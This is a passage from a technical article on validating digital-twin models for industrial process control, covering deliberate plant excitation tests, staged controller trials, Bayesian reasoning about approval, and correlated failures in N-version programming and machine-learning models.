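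Evonik gives more specific evidence from the plant than Yokogawa does. It reports about 6 percent less steam per unit of product and over 8.8 percent lower CO₂ emissions in the first applications. According to Chemical Processing, a trade publication, a paper by Evonik's researchers found that daily steam consumption at the 1-butene column fell by an average of 6 percent after an operator dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while product quality stayed within its limits. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in feedstock or throughput could explain part of the drop.

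Operators review each recommendation before acting on it, as in the DeepThermal boiler trials. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is developing a way to send the recommendations to its control systems automatically. Without another safeguard, that would remove the review in which someone who knows the column might notice a wrong equation.

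## What do deliberate plant tests add, and what do they cost?

Engineers who distrust both the historian and their equations can move the steam valve on purpose, which control engineers call *excitation*, and measure what happens. Historian data mixes the effect of the steam with the effects of whatever conditions the controller was responding to. Changes chosen by a random number generator don't depend on those conditions, so if the outlet tends to be warmer after random increases in steam than after random decreases, the steam must have warmed it.

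### Dither on the water heater

The gentlest test adds a small random signal, called *dither*, to a controller that keeps running. On the simplified heater, the steam flow becomes

$$u(t) = -0.8\,y(t) + r(t),$$

where r takes a new random value each minute and averages zero. Multiplying the heater's equation, y(t) = 0.5u(t−1) + v(t), by r(t−1) and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(y(t), r(t-1)) = 0.5\,\mathrm{cov}(u(t-1), r(t-1)) + \mathrm{cov}(v(t), r(t-1)).$$

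The disturbance v comes from the inlet temperature, which the random numbers can't affect, so the last term is zero. The gain is therefore

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(y(t), r(t-1))}{\mathrm{cov}(u(t-1), r(t-1))} = 0.5.$$

This is the true value, whereas a year of ordinary data gave −1.11. With N samples, the standard error of the estimate is about σ_v/(σ_r√N), where σ_v and σ_r are the standard deviations of the disturbance and the dither. The table shows what a standard error of 0.1 requires.

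| Dither, as a share of σ_v | Samples needed | Time | Increase in the outlet's typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10,000 | About a week | 0.3 percent |
| 30 percent | 1,100 | Under a day | 2.5 percent |

If the inlet alone would typically move the outlet by 1 K, the weaker dither typically changes the steam flow by only 0.001 kg/s. Over the whole test, both dithers add the same total squared temperature deviation. The stronger one concentrates it in a day, so the outlet is more likely to leave its limits. With the weaker one, the test takes a week, and the plant may change during that time. Halving the standard error at the same amplitude requires a test four times as long.

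An engineer can shorten these times by predicting most of v and subtracting it, because the inlet's effect keeps 95 percent of its value from one minute to the next. The same precision then takes about a tenth of the time. If the engineer gets the 95 percent wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because the dither is still independent of v.

### Which signals carry enough information

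An input is *persistently exciting* of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values, with at least one nonzero weight, is always zero. Fitting a model with n coefficients for past inputs requires an input of at least order n. A constant input has order 1, a single sine wave has order 2, and white noise, which takes an independent value at each step, has every order.

Under feedback, this condition is not enough. The heater's ordinary steam flow has every order too, because new disturbances keep reaching it through the outlet temperature, but it always equals −0.8 times that temperature. A twin that receives the last temperature and the last steam flow has a unique least-squares fit only if the determinant of their covariance matrix is above zero. With dither, it is

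$$\det\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_y^2 & -0.8\,\sigma_y^2\\ -0.8\,\sigma_y^2 & 0.64\,\sigma_y^2+\sigma_r^2\end{pmatrix} = \sigma_y^2\,\sigma_r^2,$$

where σ_y is the standard deviation of the outlet temperature. Without dither, this is zero, and every pair of coefficients with a − 0.8c = 0.887 fits equally well. With a little dither, least squares picks a ≈ 1.29 and c = 0.5 from among them.

Engineers can choose from several test signals. In a *step test*, they change one valve or set point, wait for the plant to settle, and change it back. The result is easy to read from a chart. A *pseudo-random binary sequence* (PRBS) switches an input between two levels at times that look random but follow a fixed rule. It contains both fast and slow changes, so it shows how quickly the plant responds as well as how far. With only two levels, engineers can't tell whether the response is proportional to the input,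 so those who want to fit a nonlinear model also vary the amplitude.

In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) examined how much excitation matters to modern neural networks. They tested several pretrained forecasters, including Chronos-2, which can forecast an unfamiliar series from its recent data without retraining. They gave the networks 1 to 21 days of data from simulated houses with heat pumps. Then they varied only the planned temperature of the heating water and compared the predicted change in room temperature with the simulated one. Their measure, the response gain, is 1 if the predicted changes have the right size and 0 if the forecast does not follow the simulated response at all.

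With data from an ordinary controller, Chronos-2 forecast the room temperature accurately but predicted that making the heating water 6 K warmer would have no effect on it. More days of such data improved the forecasts but not the response gain. With data from deliberate tests, the gain rose with the length and strength of the test, and it approached 1 only with the strongest test (an amplitude of 24 K) and the longest record. Training on data from such tests in other buildings reduced the need for tests in a new building but didn't remove it.

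A simple linear model estimated the response better in most settings and recovered part of it even from unexcited data. Amria and colleagues expected the simulated houses to behave almost linearly, which makes this result less surprising. They also had 131 days of data from a real house in Trondheim, but the house ran under its own controller throughout, so they had no measured response to compare with the predictions.

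### Three hours of exploration against a week of records

The clearest comparison on real equipment is an older study, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018). The researchers worked on a server floor in a large Google data centre, where many dozens of air handlers, each with a fan and a water valve, cool the air with chilled water. They fitted a linear model that predicted temperatures and air pressures every 30 seconds from the previous five readings, and used it for *model predictive control* (MPC). An MPC controller simulates possible future moves in a model, applies the first move of the best plan, and then plans again from new measurements.

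They fitted the same type of model to three data sets. The first came from three hours in which every fan and valve followed its own random walk, within a range taken from past operation and with a limit on each change. The second was a week of records from the existing controllers. The third came from three hours in which a controller kept refitting its model and acted on it as if it were correct, without exploring. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day.

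| Data behind the model | Cost of fan power and water | Share of readings near both targets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 85.8 percent |
| 1 week of ordinary records | 117.9 | 77.2 percent |
| 3 hours of control without exploration | 140.4 | 87.9 percent |

The costs are in arbitrary units and cover only the readings near both targets. Three hours of exploration produced a better controller than a week of records from the existing controllers. Lazic and colleagues explain that the existing controllers kept a fixed difference between the temperatures of the air leaving each unit and the water entering it, so a model fitted to those records might learn that rule instead of the effect of the valves.

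However, the advantage over ordinary records was only 7 percent in this table and less than 1 percent when all readings counted, and each model was tested for only one day. The model fitted to ordinary records also kept temperatures and pressures near their targets most of the time. Frequent replanning from new measurements probably helped, as in the Dream-MPC experiment.

In simulated control trials by Amria and colleagues, the pretrained network did well even when it started from unexcited data. They suspect that the planner's own varied actions provided the missing excitation. The third result is relevant to this suggestion because, in the data centre, a controller that learned from its own actions without deliberate exploration was the most expensive of the three.

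Lazic and colleagues also ran the first model for a day and compared it with a week under the existing controllers, which had the same targets. The quadratic objective that the controller minimised was 17.9 percent lower. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) repeats that figure as a cost reduction, but the saving in money was 6 percent, or about 9 percent for a version that directly controlled the air in front of the servers. The existing controllers were cheaper when the supply water was cold and the server load was low. Lazic and colleagues say that measuring the saving precisely would require longer experiments.

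Comparable experiments on working plants from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *BuilDyn* (2026) compared ways of generating data in simulated buildings. Data from three kinds of excitation covered more of the conditions that a learning controller visited than data from two standard controllers did. This supports using excitation to widen the range of conditions the data covers, but the evidence is again only from simulation.

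### What tests cost in industry

The process industries have long experience with plant tests because every MPC project needs a model. A 2013 conference abstract, *Non-Invasive Closed Loop Step Testing Technology for MPC Applications*, counts more than 6,000 installations of one MPC product alone. A large installation may have over a hundred variables and more than 500 response curves, which become inaccurate as equipment fouls and catalysts age. Conventional retesting and remodelling may take an experienced engineer several weeks, and automated tests still require one to two weeks of uneconomic operation. The abstract promotes a less disruptive method, which is a reason to stress these costs, but other practitioners complain too. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects* calls step tests "vexatious and expensive" and warns that they can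 break safety and environmental limits.

Some projects avoid the tests. *Step-Test Free Apc Implementation Using Dynamic Simulation* (2006) reports that step tests were not feasible on a column that separates propylene from propane at the Scanraff refinery in Sweden, so the engineers designed the controller with a physical model. They depended on that model's equations until the controller ran on the column.

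Moving several inputs at once saves time. If ten valves each need a day of dither, testing them one after another takes ten days, but with independent random signals on all ten, an engineer can estimate every effect from one day's data. Each signal adds some noise to the estimates for the other valves unless the model accounts for that signal. Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* describes an automated package that the oil company Tesoro chose for a crude oil unit partly because it could move all the inputs together.

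### Choosing a test the plant can tolerate

A *plant-friendly* test limits how far and how often the inputs move and keeps the outputs within bounds. Yokogawa sells an automated version in which the engineer sets a maximum step size and a minimum time between steps, and the controller keeps the plant within chosen limits during the test. The 2013 abstract describes another version, in which the engineer sets how much profit the test may sacrifice. The test then runs in the background for longer, at a small amplitude.

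Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006), in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, looked for the cheapest test that still serves the controller's needs. On the water heater, the required accuracy depends on which controller is up for approval. The integral controller tuned on the wrong-sign twin is unstable if the true gain is positive, so rejecting it requires only the sign. A standard error of 0.25 would do, which takes 27 hours with 10 percent dither. The learned controller, u = −1.6y, is stable on the simplified heater only if the gain is below 0.625. If the estimate came out at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, the gain could still be as high as 0.66 at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out instability would take a standard error of 0.076, or 12 days of the same dither. (Both times again assume the crude analysis.)

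*Safe exploration* methods choose each experiment from the results of earlier ones and try to avoid dangerous settings. A common type starts from a controller setting that is known to be safe and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the measured results. It tries a new setting θ only if

$$\mu(\theta) + \kappa\,\sigma(\theta) \le \text{limit},$$

where μ is the predicted deviation, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets the margin. Each safe result reduces the uncertainty nearby and permits a slightly bolder setting.

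The guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind σ are right. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process needs a description of the noise as well as a kernel. If the kernel assumes the plant is smoother than it is, σ is too small and the method accepts settings it should reject. Many methods also assume that the plant doesn't change between experiments. Some reinforcement learning methods only keep constraint violations low on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

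In a compressor, too high a pressure can make the flow reverse, a dangerous instability called surge. Guerrero, González and Rojas (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control*, write that operators can accept only short tests with the controller running. Their method looks for the smallest change to the existing controller that meets the specifications. It learns from historian data which settings have worked, tries a few new ones in short step tests, and stays in a "trust region" around the current tuning. They assume the plant stayed the same throughout the historian data. Their results come from simulations, so nobody has yet tested that assumption on a compressor with this method.

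### What small tests cannot reach

Dither makes small random changes around normal operation, so it measures the plant's response near those conditions. A few hours of it would distinguish heater A from heater B, whose steam gains differ by a factor of seven, but not from heater C, because C can't condense more than 0.024 kg/s of extra steam and dither almost never raises the flow that far.

With a larger step, engineers can find this ceiling without waiting for a cold spell. Suppose they switch the controller off on a mild day and hold the steam flow 0.030 kg/s above normal. Heater A's outlet settles 1.5 K above its set point and heater C's 1.2 K above its own, so both stay within the 2 K limit. The engineers may have to repeat the step several times because drift in the inlet temperature can easily hide a difference of 0.3 K. In an interview with McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive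 Control*, MPC specialist Mark Darby recommends testing near expected limits as well as at the normal operating point, with preliminary tests to find suitable step sizes.

Deliberate tests become too dangerous near a real hazard. The Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, has a reactor that can overheat uncontrollably. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) therefore varied the purge flow instead of the reactor temperature, even though the plant was only simulated. On a real plant, no one will cause a runaway reaction or a pump failure to improve a twin. For emergencies, engineers still depend on physics, the few recorded events, and protection systems that don't use the twin.

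### A sugar mill in Queensland

A plant test can also overturn what experienced engineers believe. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes a mid-1990s project at the Victoria sugar mill in Australia. Each mill crushed cane that fell from a chute through an adjustable flap. The engineers believed that closing the flap reduced the torque on the rollers, and the existing controller used the flap to regulate torque.

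Models fitted to excited data repeatedly showed no effect of the flap on torque. The engineers were not convinced, so the team ran a simpler test, switching off the feedback and moving the flap. Over about eight minutes the torque didn't respond appreciably, while the cane in the chute rose almost to its upper limit. The old controller had worked acceptably for years, despite a wrong idea of what the flap did, because it controlled the chute level indirectly. When the chute filled, the controller sped up the mill, which lowered the torque, and the controller then opened the flap, which emptied the chute.

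The test signals were large, at 30 percent of full scale for the mill speed and 20 percent for the flap. Bitmead says that smaller signals would not have been visible among the disturbances from different varieties of cane. He expected some loss of juice during the tests, but nobody measured it.

The team then tried new controllers on the mill. The first, based on a model from the first experiment, performed poorly. The team compared predicted and measured signals and found the model accurate only for the slow changes typical of the old controller. A second design also failed its trial. The team repeated the excitation with this second controller in the loop, fitted a new model and designed a third controller, which the mill accepted. Judging a controller took more than twelve hours of operation, because the cane had to vary enough to test it.

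### Data for refitting and data for judging

After the first controller failed, the team used its trial data to find where the model was wrong and to help shape the next design. Those data could then no longer serve as an independent test of that design, so the team needed another trial. The same applies to dither on the water heater. If engineers use the week's data to correct the twin's gain, they need a second test to check the corrected twin, and should reserve it in advance as they would any acceptance set. The second test is more demanding if it uses a different dither amplitude.

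How the twin is scored also matters. With 10 percent dither, the wrong-sign twin's prediction error on the simplified heater rises only from 0.21 to 0.27 of the outlet's variance, so it still scores better on prediction error than the model with the true gain and no disturbance model. A better test is whether the twin's errors follow the dither. A twin with the right gain would show a slope of zero, but the wrong-sign twin's error rises by 1.61 K for each unit of dither, with a standard error of about 0.3 from two hours of data.

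### Staged trials of the controller

Running the new controller on the plant measures its behavior, which even a corrected twin can only predict. In a staged trial, engineers first let the new controller depart only slightly from the old one, allow larger departures if the results support them, and return to the old controller if the measured temperature goes out of bounds.

On the water heater, they could raise the controller's gain K in u = −Ky from 0.8 to 1.6 in steps. The table shows how much of a deviation carries over to the next minute, and the outlet's typical deviation in multiples of the disturbance's standard deviation. It assumes that disturbances are independent from minute to minute.

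| K | Carry-over, heater A | Carry-over, heater B | Typical deviation, A | Typical deviation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 1.4 | 0.15 | −0.75 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | −1.10 | 1.01 | Grows without limit |

At K = 1.0, heater B does slightly better than heater A, so an engineer who watched only the size of the deviations would be encouraged to continue. But the carry-over already shows the problem, because a twin of heater A predicts 0.25 and heater B delivers −0.05. About three hours of data are enough to distinguish these two values. The engineers should therefore write down the twin's prediction for each stage beforehand, and stop to find the reason if the plant behaves differently, even if it behaves well.

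The table also shows that a smoothness assumption can fail. A smooth curve through heater B's deviations at K = 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 would predict a deviation of about 2.3 at K = 1.6, but the actual deviation at that setting has no upper limit. Near a stability boundary, small steps and a reliable fallback protect the plant better than extrapolation.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a formal rule for such decisions. The rule approves a controller, rejects it or abstains, and keeps a conventional controller as the fallback. It limits the probability that a controller is both approved and unsafe, which is weaker than limiting the share of approved controllers that are unsafe. With a 5 percent limit, a rule that approved one controller in ten could be wrong about half of those it approved. The guarantee also applies only to an agreed distribution of operating conditions. The tests used a papermaking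 twin and the Tennessee Eastman simulation, so they didn't show how well the rule works on a real plant.

A staged trial covers only the conditions that occur during it. DeepThermal's boiler trials lasted an hour or two, and even a month-long trial on the water heater in July would include no cold spell. The engineers could therefore approve the controller conditionally, capping the extra steam at 0.024 kg/s until they have run a step test to measure how the heater responds above that. The drawback is that if the plant turns out to be heater A, the capped controller would miss the 2 K limit in the cold spell, just as it would on heater C.

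## How much should agreement with the twin count?

No staged trial covers every condition, so approval still rests partly on how the controller performed in the twin. Engineers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a pass in the twin should change their opinion of the controller. The answer depends mostly on how often a faulty controller would also pass.

### What a pass changes

Suppose that 80 percent of the controllers put forward for approval are sound, 10 percent have an error inside the covered region and 10 percent have one outside it. In a twin that shares their data, 95 percent of the sound controllers pass, along with 10 percent of those with an inside error and 90 percent of those with an outside error. These inputs are illustrative and come from no plant. The chance that a controller has an outside error, given that it passed, is then

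$$\frac{0.10\times0.90}{0.80\times0.95+0.10\times0.10+0.10\times0.90}=\frac{0.09}{0.86}\approx 10.5\%.$$

The last column of the table replaces the twin with an independent test. In that test, 95 percent of sound controllers pass and 20 percent of faulty ones pass, wherever the error is.

| Kind of controller | Before any test | After a pass in the twin | After a pass in the independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
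| Sound | 80% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| Error inside the covered region | 10% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Error outside the covered region | 10% | 10.5% | 2.5% |

Testing in the twin screens out most controllers with inside errors but not those with outside errors, whose share rises slightly because other controllers fail. The independent test is worse than the twin at finding inside errors, but only 5 percent of the controllers that pass it are faulty, compared with 11.6 percent for the twin. If the two results are independent for controllers of the same kind, 2.7 percent of the controllers that pass both tests are faulty, nearly all of them with outside errors.

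A controller's failure in the twin is much stronger evidence than a pass. Of the controllers that fail, 71 percent really are faulty, so the twin is worth running first, if only to keep faulty controllers off the plant.

The share of controllers with an outside error is almost the same among those that pass as among all candidates. Training in the twin can raise that share, because it favours controllers that exploit the twin's errors. If 30 percent of candidates had an outside error and only 60 percent were sound, 32 percent of those that passed would have an outside error.

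Adding more twins fitted to the same data doesn't help much. Even if their results were independent, which they would not be, a pass in a second twin would lower the outside errors only from 10.5 to 10.1 percent. Passes in ten twins would lower them to 6.8 percent, but 40 percent of the sound controllers would fail at least once.

### Why separate teams fail in the same places

Software engineers met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Some engineers also proposed it as an easy way to test. They would run two versions on many inputs and assume the output was correct whenever both agreed, without any other check. Approving a controller because it does well in a twin fitted to the controller's training records relies on a similar assumption.

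Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens if some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. Two teams that never communicate both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

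where p is the average of θ. Independence would give p² alone, so it holds only if θ is the same for every input. Making the programs better doesn't make their failures independent as long as some inputs remain harder than others.

The same calculation applies to models of a plant, with operating conditions in place of inputs. Suppose θ, the probability that a model fails in a given condition, is 0.6 in 5 percent of conditions and 0.01 in the rest. The average failure probability p is then 0.0395. If two models failed independently, both would fail 0.16 percent of the time. In fact both fail 1.8 percent of the time, about 12 times as often. When one model fails, the other has a 46 percent chance of failing too.

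Voting can increase the failure rate. In the difficult 5 percent of conditions, most models are wrong, so the majority of a very large group would be wrong in practically all of those conditions. The group would fail in 5 percent of conditions, compared with 3.95 percent for a single model. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example, in which adding versions makes the system less reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated a milder case, in which no more than a tenth of the programmers' versions fail on any input and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A vote among five versions reduces failures by a factor of about 100, whereas independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. They chose these values of θ themselves because nobody had measured any.

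The formula extends to a twin and a controller built by different methods. If θ_T and θ_C are their chances of failing in a given condition, and p_T and p_C the averages, both fail with probability

$$E[\theta_T\theta_C] = p_T\,p_C + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_T,\theta_C).$$

The covariance is positive if both tend to fail in the same conditions, as they will if both lack the same data. It can also be negative, for example when each fails with probability 0.6 in a separate 5 percent of conditions and with probability 0.01 elsewhere. They then fail together less than half as often as they would if their failures were independent. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it tends to fail in different conditions from the first, even if it is no more accurate on average.

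### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Before accepting a program, they ran it on 200 random cases, using different cases for each program so that the screening would not remove shared faults.

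They then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared their results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

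About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults affected programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which fails in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and checked for only one. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to some parts of the problem being harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested.

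The experiment set off a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the student programmers had not followed a rigorous process and that the testing was inadequate. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process". In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published, and that the critics had never tested for independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method closely related to the critics' own. That study, run by a group that included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

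The objection about process is reasonable, since better methods might remove some shared faults. But testing may remove the unshared faults first and leave the shared ones, because Knight and Leveson suggested that unusual mistakes are the easiest to catch. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. The same could happen when engineers debug a twin and a controller against the same held-out weeks of data.

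In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004, a 17-fold improvement. Their published failure counts imply that the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They traced many of the joint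 failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the programs' shared specification.

Independence is hard to demonstrate even where it exists. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. The problem also arises at higher failure rates. If a twin and a second test each miss one faulty controller in 100, together they would miss one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. Checking that would take tens of thousands of faulty controllers, which no plant has.

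### Does a different type of model help?

Changing the type of model gives some variety even when the data stay the same. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model, including linear regression, decision-tree methods and neural networks, on the same Californian house prices. The errors of every pair were positively correlated, most strongly for similar algorithms. On a set of small photographs, however, two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, made errors that were only weakly correlated with those of the other models.

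Part of the correlation for house prices may arise because the data don't include every reason a district was expensive, which would have made every model underestimate prices there. Li and colleagues also tested on a random fifth of the same data, so the experiment measures agreement under familiar conditions. A neural network and a decision tree could agree away from the water heater's recorded line just because both happened to use the temperature and not the steam.

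Large language models provide a larger test, because different companies train them on overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, at least about twice the baseline. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5 percent, but a user without an answer key would not have known which model that was.

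### The inverse crime

An *inverse problem* is one of working back from measurements to their cause, such as finding the structure of a body from the way it scatters sound. Researchers often test a method for solving such problems on simulated measurements, for which they know the right answer. If they use the same model to simulate the measurements and to interpret them, they are testing the method on its own assumptions, which is called an *inverse crime*. David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term in a textbook, and *The inverse crime* quotes their rule that the simulator should have "no connection to the inverse solver".

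*Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, a textbook chapter, notes that using one computational grid both to simulate data and to reconstruct from it sometimes gives an unrealistically perfect reconstruction. Similarly, if engineers simulate a year of the water heater's operation with the wrong-sign twin, driven by independent random disturbances, and fit a second twin to the result, they will recover the gain of −1.11 almost exactly. This shows that the fitting program works, but it provides no evidence about the heater, whose gain is 0.5.

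Training a controller in a neural network and approving it in the same network is very close to an inverse crime. The analogy is looser if engineers fit the twin and the controller separately to historian data, because those data come from a real plant. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) makes a similar defence. Its training and test data came from the same simulator, but its method learned only from the training examples and had no access to the simulator. The paper adds that in real use, the same device might well produce both sets of measurements. That is a fair defence for an imaging device that will keep working under the same conditions, but a new controller changes the plant's operating conditions.

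The usual remedies also show how different two models need to be. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of imaging with electrical currents, recommends an independent simulator, or at least a much finer grid that doesn't just subdivide the first. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trained a method for inverse scattering on data from one numerical scheme and tested it on data from two less accurate ones, which differed from the original by up to 10 percent. Such a test can reveal that a method depends on rounding and grid errors. But all three schemes approximate the same physical equations, so an effect missing from the equations is missing from every test. Similarly, a second twin fitted to the same data can't reveal an effect missing from that data, even if its architecture is different.

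Some uses of a shared simulator are legitimate. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) acknowledges that it arguably commits the inverse crime, but argues that it only compares training methods with one another and that their ranking should hold under a different simulator. The paper tested this by varying the simulated blur, and the ranking held. Engineers could run a similar test on controllers by varying the twin's steam gain and checking whether the same candidate still ranks first. The range of gains would have to come from outside the historian, because varying the gain between −1.0 and −1.2 would leave the wrong controller in first place.

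### Forecasts and climate models

Weather forecasters use a similar method, the *identical-twin experiment*. To estimate how much a new satellite would improve forecasts, they run a weather model and treat its output as the true weather. They then feed simulated satellite readings from this run into a second run of the same model and see how quickly it approaches the first. Since both runs use the same equations, a forecast can go wrong only because of its starting point or missing readings. A real forecast is also affected by errors in the model, so the experiment's results tend to be too optimistic. Using a different model for the "true" weather reduces the problem.

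If the plant is heater C, a twin with heater A's equations is too optimistic in the same way, because those equations leave out heater C's limit on steam. The analogy with forecasting is close for a controller tuned and tested in one twin. However, forecasters see the real weather the next day whatever they predicted, while a plant owner sees the result of a new control action only after someone takes it.

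Climate scientists compare many models, and they cannot wait for the outcome when a prediction is about the distant future. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered several arguments for giving special weight to predictions on which models agree. She concluded that, for the climate models of the time, none of these arguments justified calling such a prediction likely to be true or becoming much more confident in it. The models were not a systematic sample of the plausible alternatives, and modelling groups share ideas and sometimes code.

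Bayes' rule puts a limit on what agreement can achieve. Let s be the chance that, if a prediction is false, an error common to all the models makes every one of them predict it anyway. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{all agree}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{all agree}\mid\text{false})} \le \frac{1}{s},$$

however many models there are. With s = 0.1, the ratio cannot exceed 10, so unanimous agreement could raise a 50 percent belief to 91 percent at most. For twins fitted to the same records, s may be close to 1 outside the covered region, and agreement there is then worth nothing.

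Climate models rest largely on physical laws, so they are better protected than a data-driven twin against physically impossible predictions, such as steam cooling water. But the plant owner has the advantage that an engineer can often check the twin's prediction by opening the real valve, whereas nobody can run a trial on next century's climate.

### When agreement does confirm

Defenders of comparing models, which philosophers call *robustness analysis*, reply that agreement can be good evidence if the models differ in the assumption that is in doubt. The limit of 1/s supports this reply, since varied models can make s small.

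On the simplified water heater, an energy balance gives a steam gain of 0.5 without using the historian, and a dither test can measure the gain independently of the balance. Suppose the test has a standard error of 0.1. If both methods are right, the measured value will fall within 0.1 of the calculated one about 68 percent of the time. If the test went wrong, the result might land anywhere between −1.5 and +1.5, with a 7 percent chance of falling within 0.1 of the calculated value. Agreement this close is then about ten times as likely if both methods are right as it is if the test went wrong.

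By contrast, the ten wrong-sign twins in the ensemble would agree closely whether the heater's true gain were 0.2 or 0.8. Their fitted gains would cluster around −1.16 in the first case and −0.99 in the second. Both have the wrong sign, so the twins' agreement provides no reason to believe the sign.

Agreement with published science also needs a comparison with chance. Simethy and colleagues checked their fitted twin for eight known links between substances in wastewater treatment. Six were stronger than 5 percent of the largest effect on the same substance, and the other two fell just short. They had not fitted the twin to any mechanistic model, so this agreement is evidence from outside the plant's records. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other links would pass the same threshold. If three quarters of all possible links did, one would expect six out of eight by chance.

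Evidence from the running plant avoids some of these questions. *Automated and Systematic Digital Twins Testing for Industrial Processes* (Ma, Kassler and colleagues, 2023) describes a twin of a furnace that heats steel bars at a forge in Karlskoga, Sweden. The twin uses equations for heating and cooling, and a learning controller trains in it. To test the twin, a program takes a snapshot of live production data, has the twin predict what comes next, and compares the prediction with a second snapshot. The test can reveal that the furnace's behavior has drifted from the twin's. But if the old controls are still running the furnace, the snapshots test the twin only under those controls. Ma and colleagues also suggest using the measured errors to tune the twin, after which the same snapshots can't serve as an independent test.

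### What an approval should state

A reader of the approval needs to know whether the pass rate is the 10 percent for inside errors or closer to the 90 percent for outside errors. That requires four pieces of information, given here for the controller u = −1.6y and a twin that behaves like heater A.

| The approval should state | On the water heater |
|---|---|
| What data the twin and the controller share | Last year's rows, the same thermometer, and u = −0.8y in force throughout |
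| Which conditions the engineers tested | Inlet temperatures from the recorded year; no colder weather, no stuck valve |
| How much of the rollout lay outside the covered region | 83 percent of the time more than 0.1 units from the recorded line; 0.5 percent above the highest recorded steam flow |
| What evidence comes from elsewhere | An energy balance and a dither test near normal operation; nothing above 0.024 kg/s of extra steam |

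The percentages hold if the simulated outlet temperature is normally distributed around its set point with a standard deviation of 0.58 K. They apply only to the twin, and the plant may spend more time out of range than the twin predicts. A staged trial can measure the real percentage.

The third entry needs both numbers. The first is alarming, but for most of that time the controller is doing something that a dither test and a staged trial can check. The second is small, about seven minutes a day, and covers the conditions in which heater C would fail. The cap of 0.024 kg/s would reduce the second number to zero, and the approval should then list the cap as a condition. If the fourth entry were empty, the twin would be the engineers' only evidence of what happens during 83 percent of the rollout.

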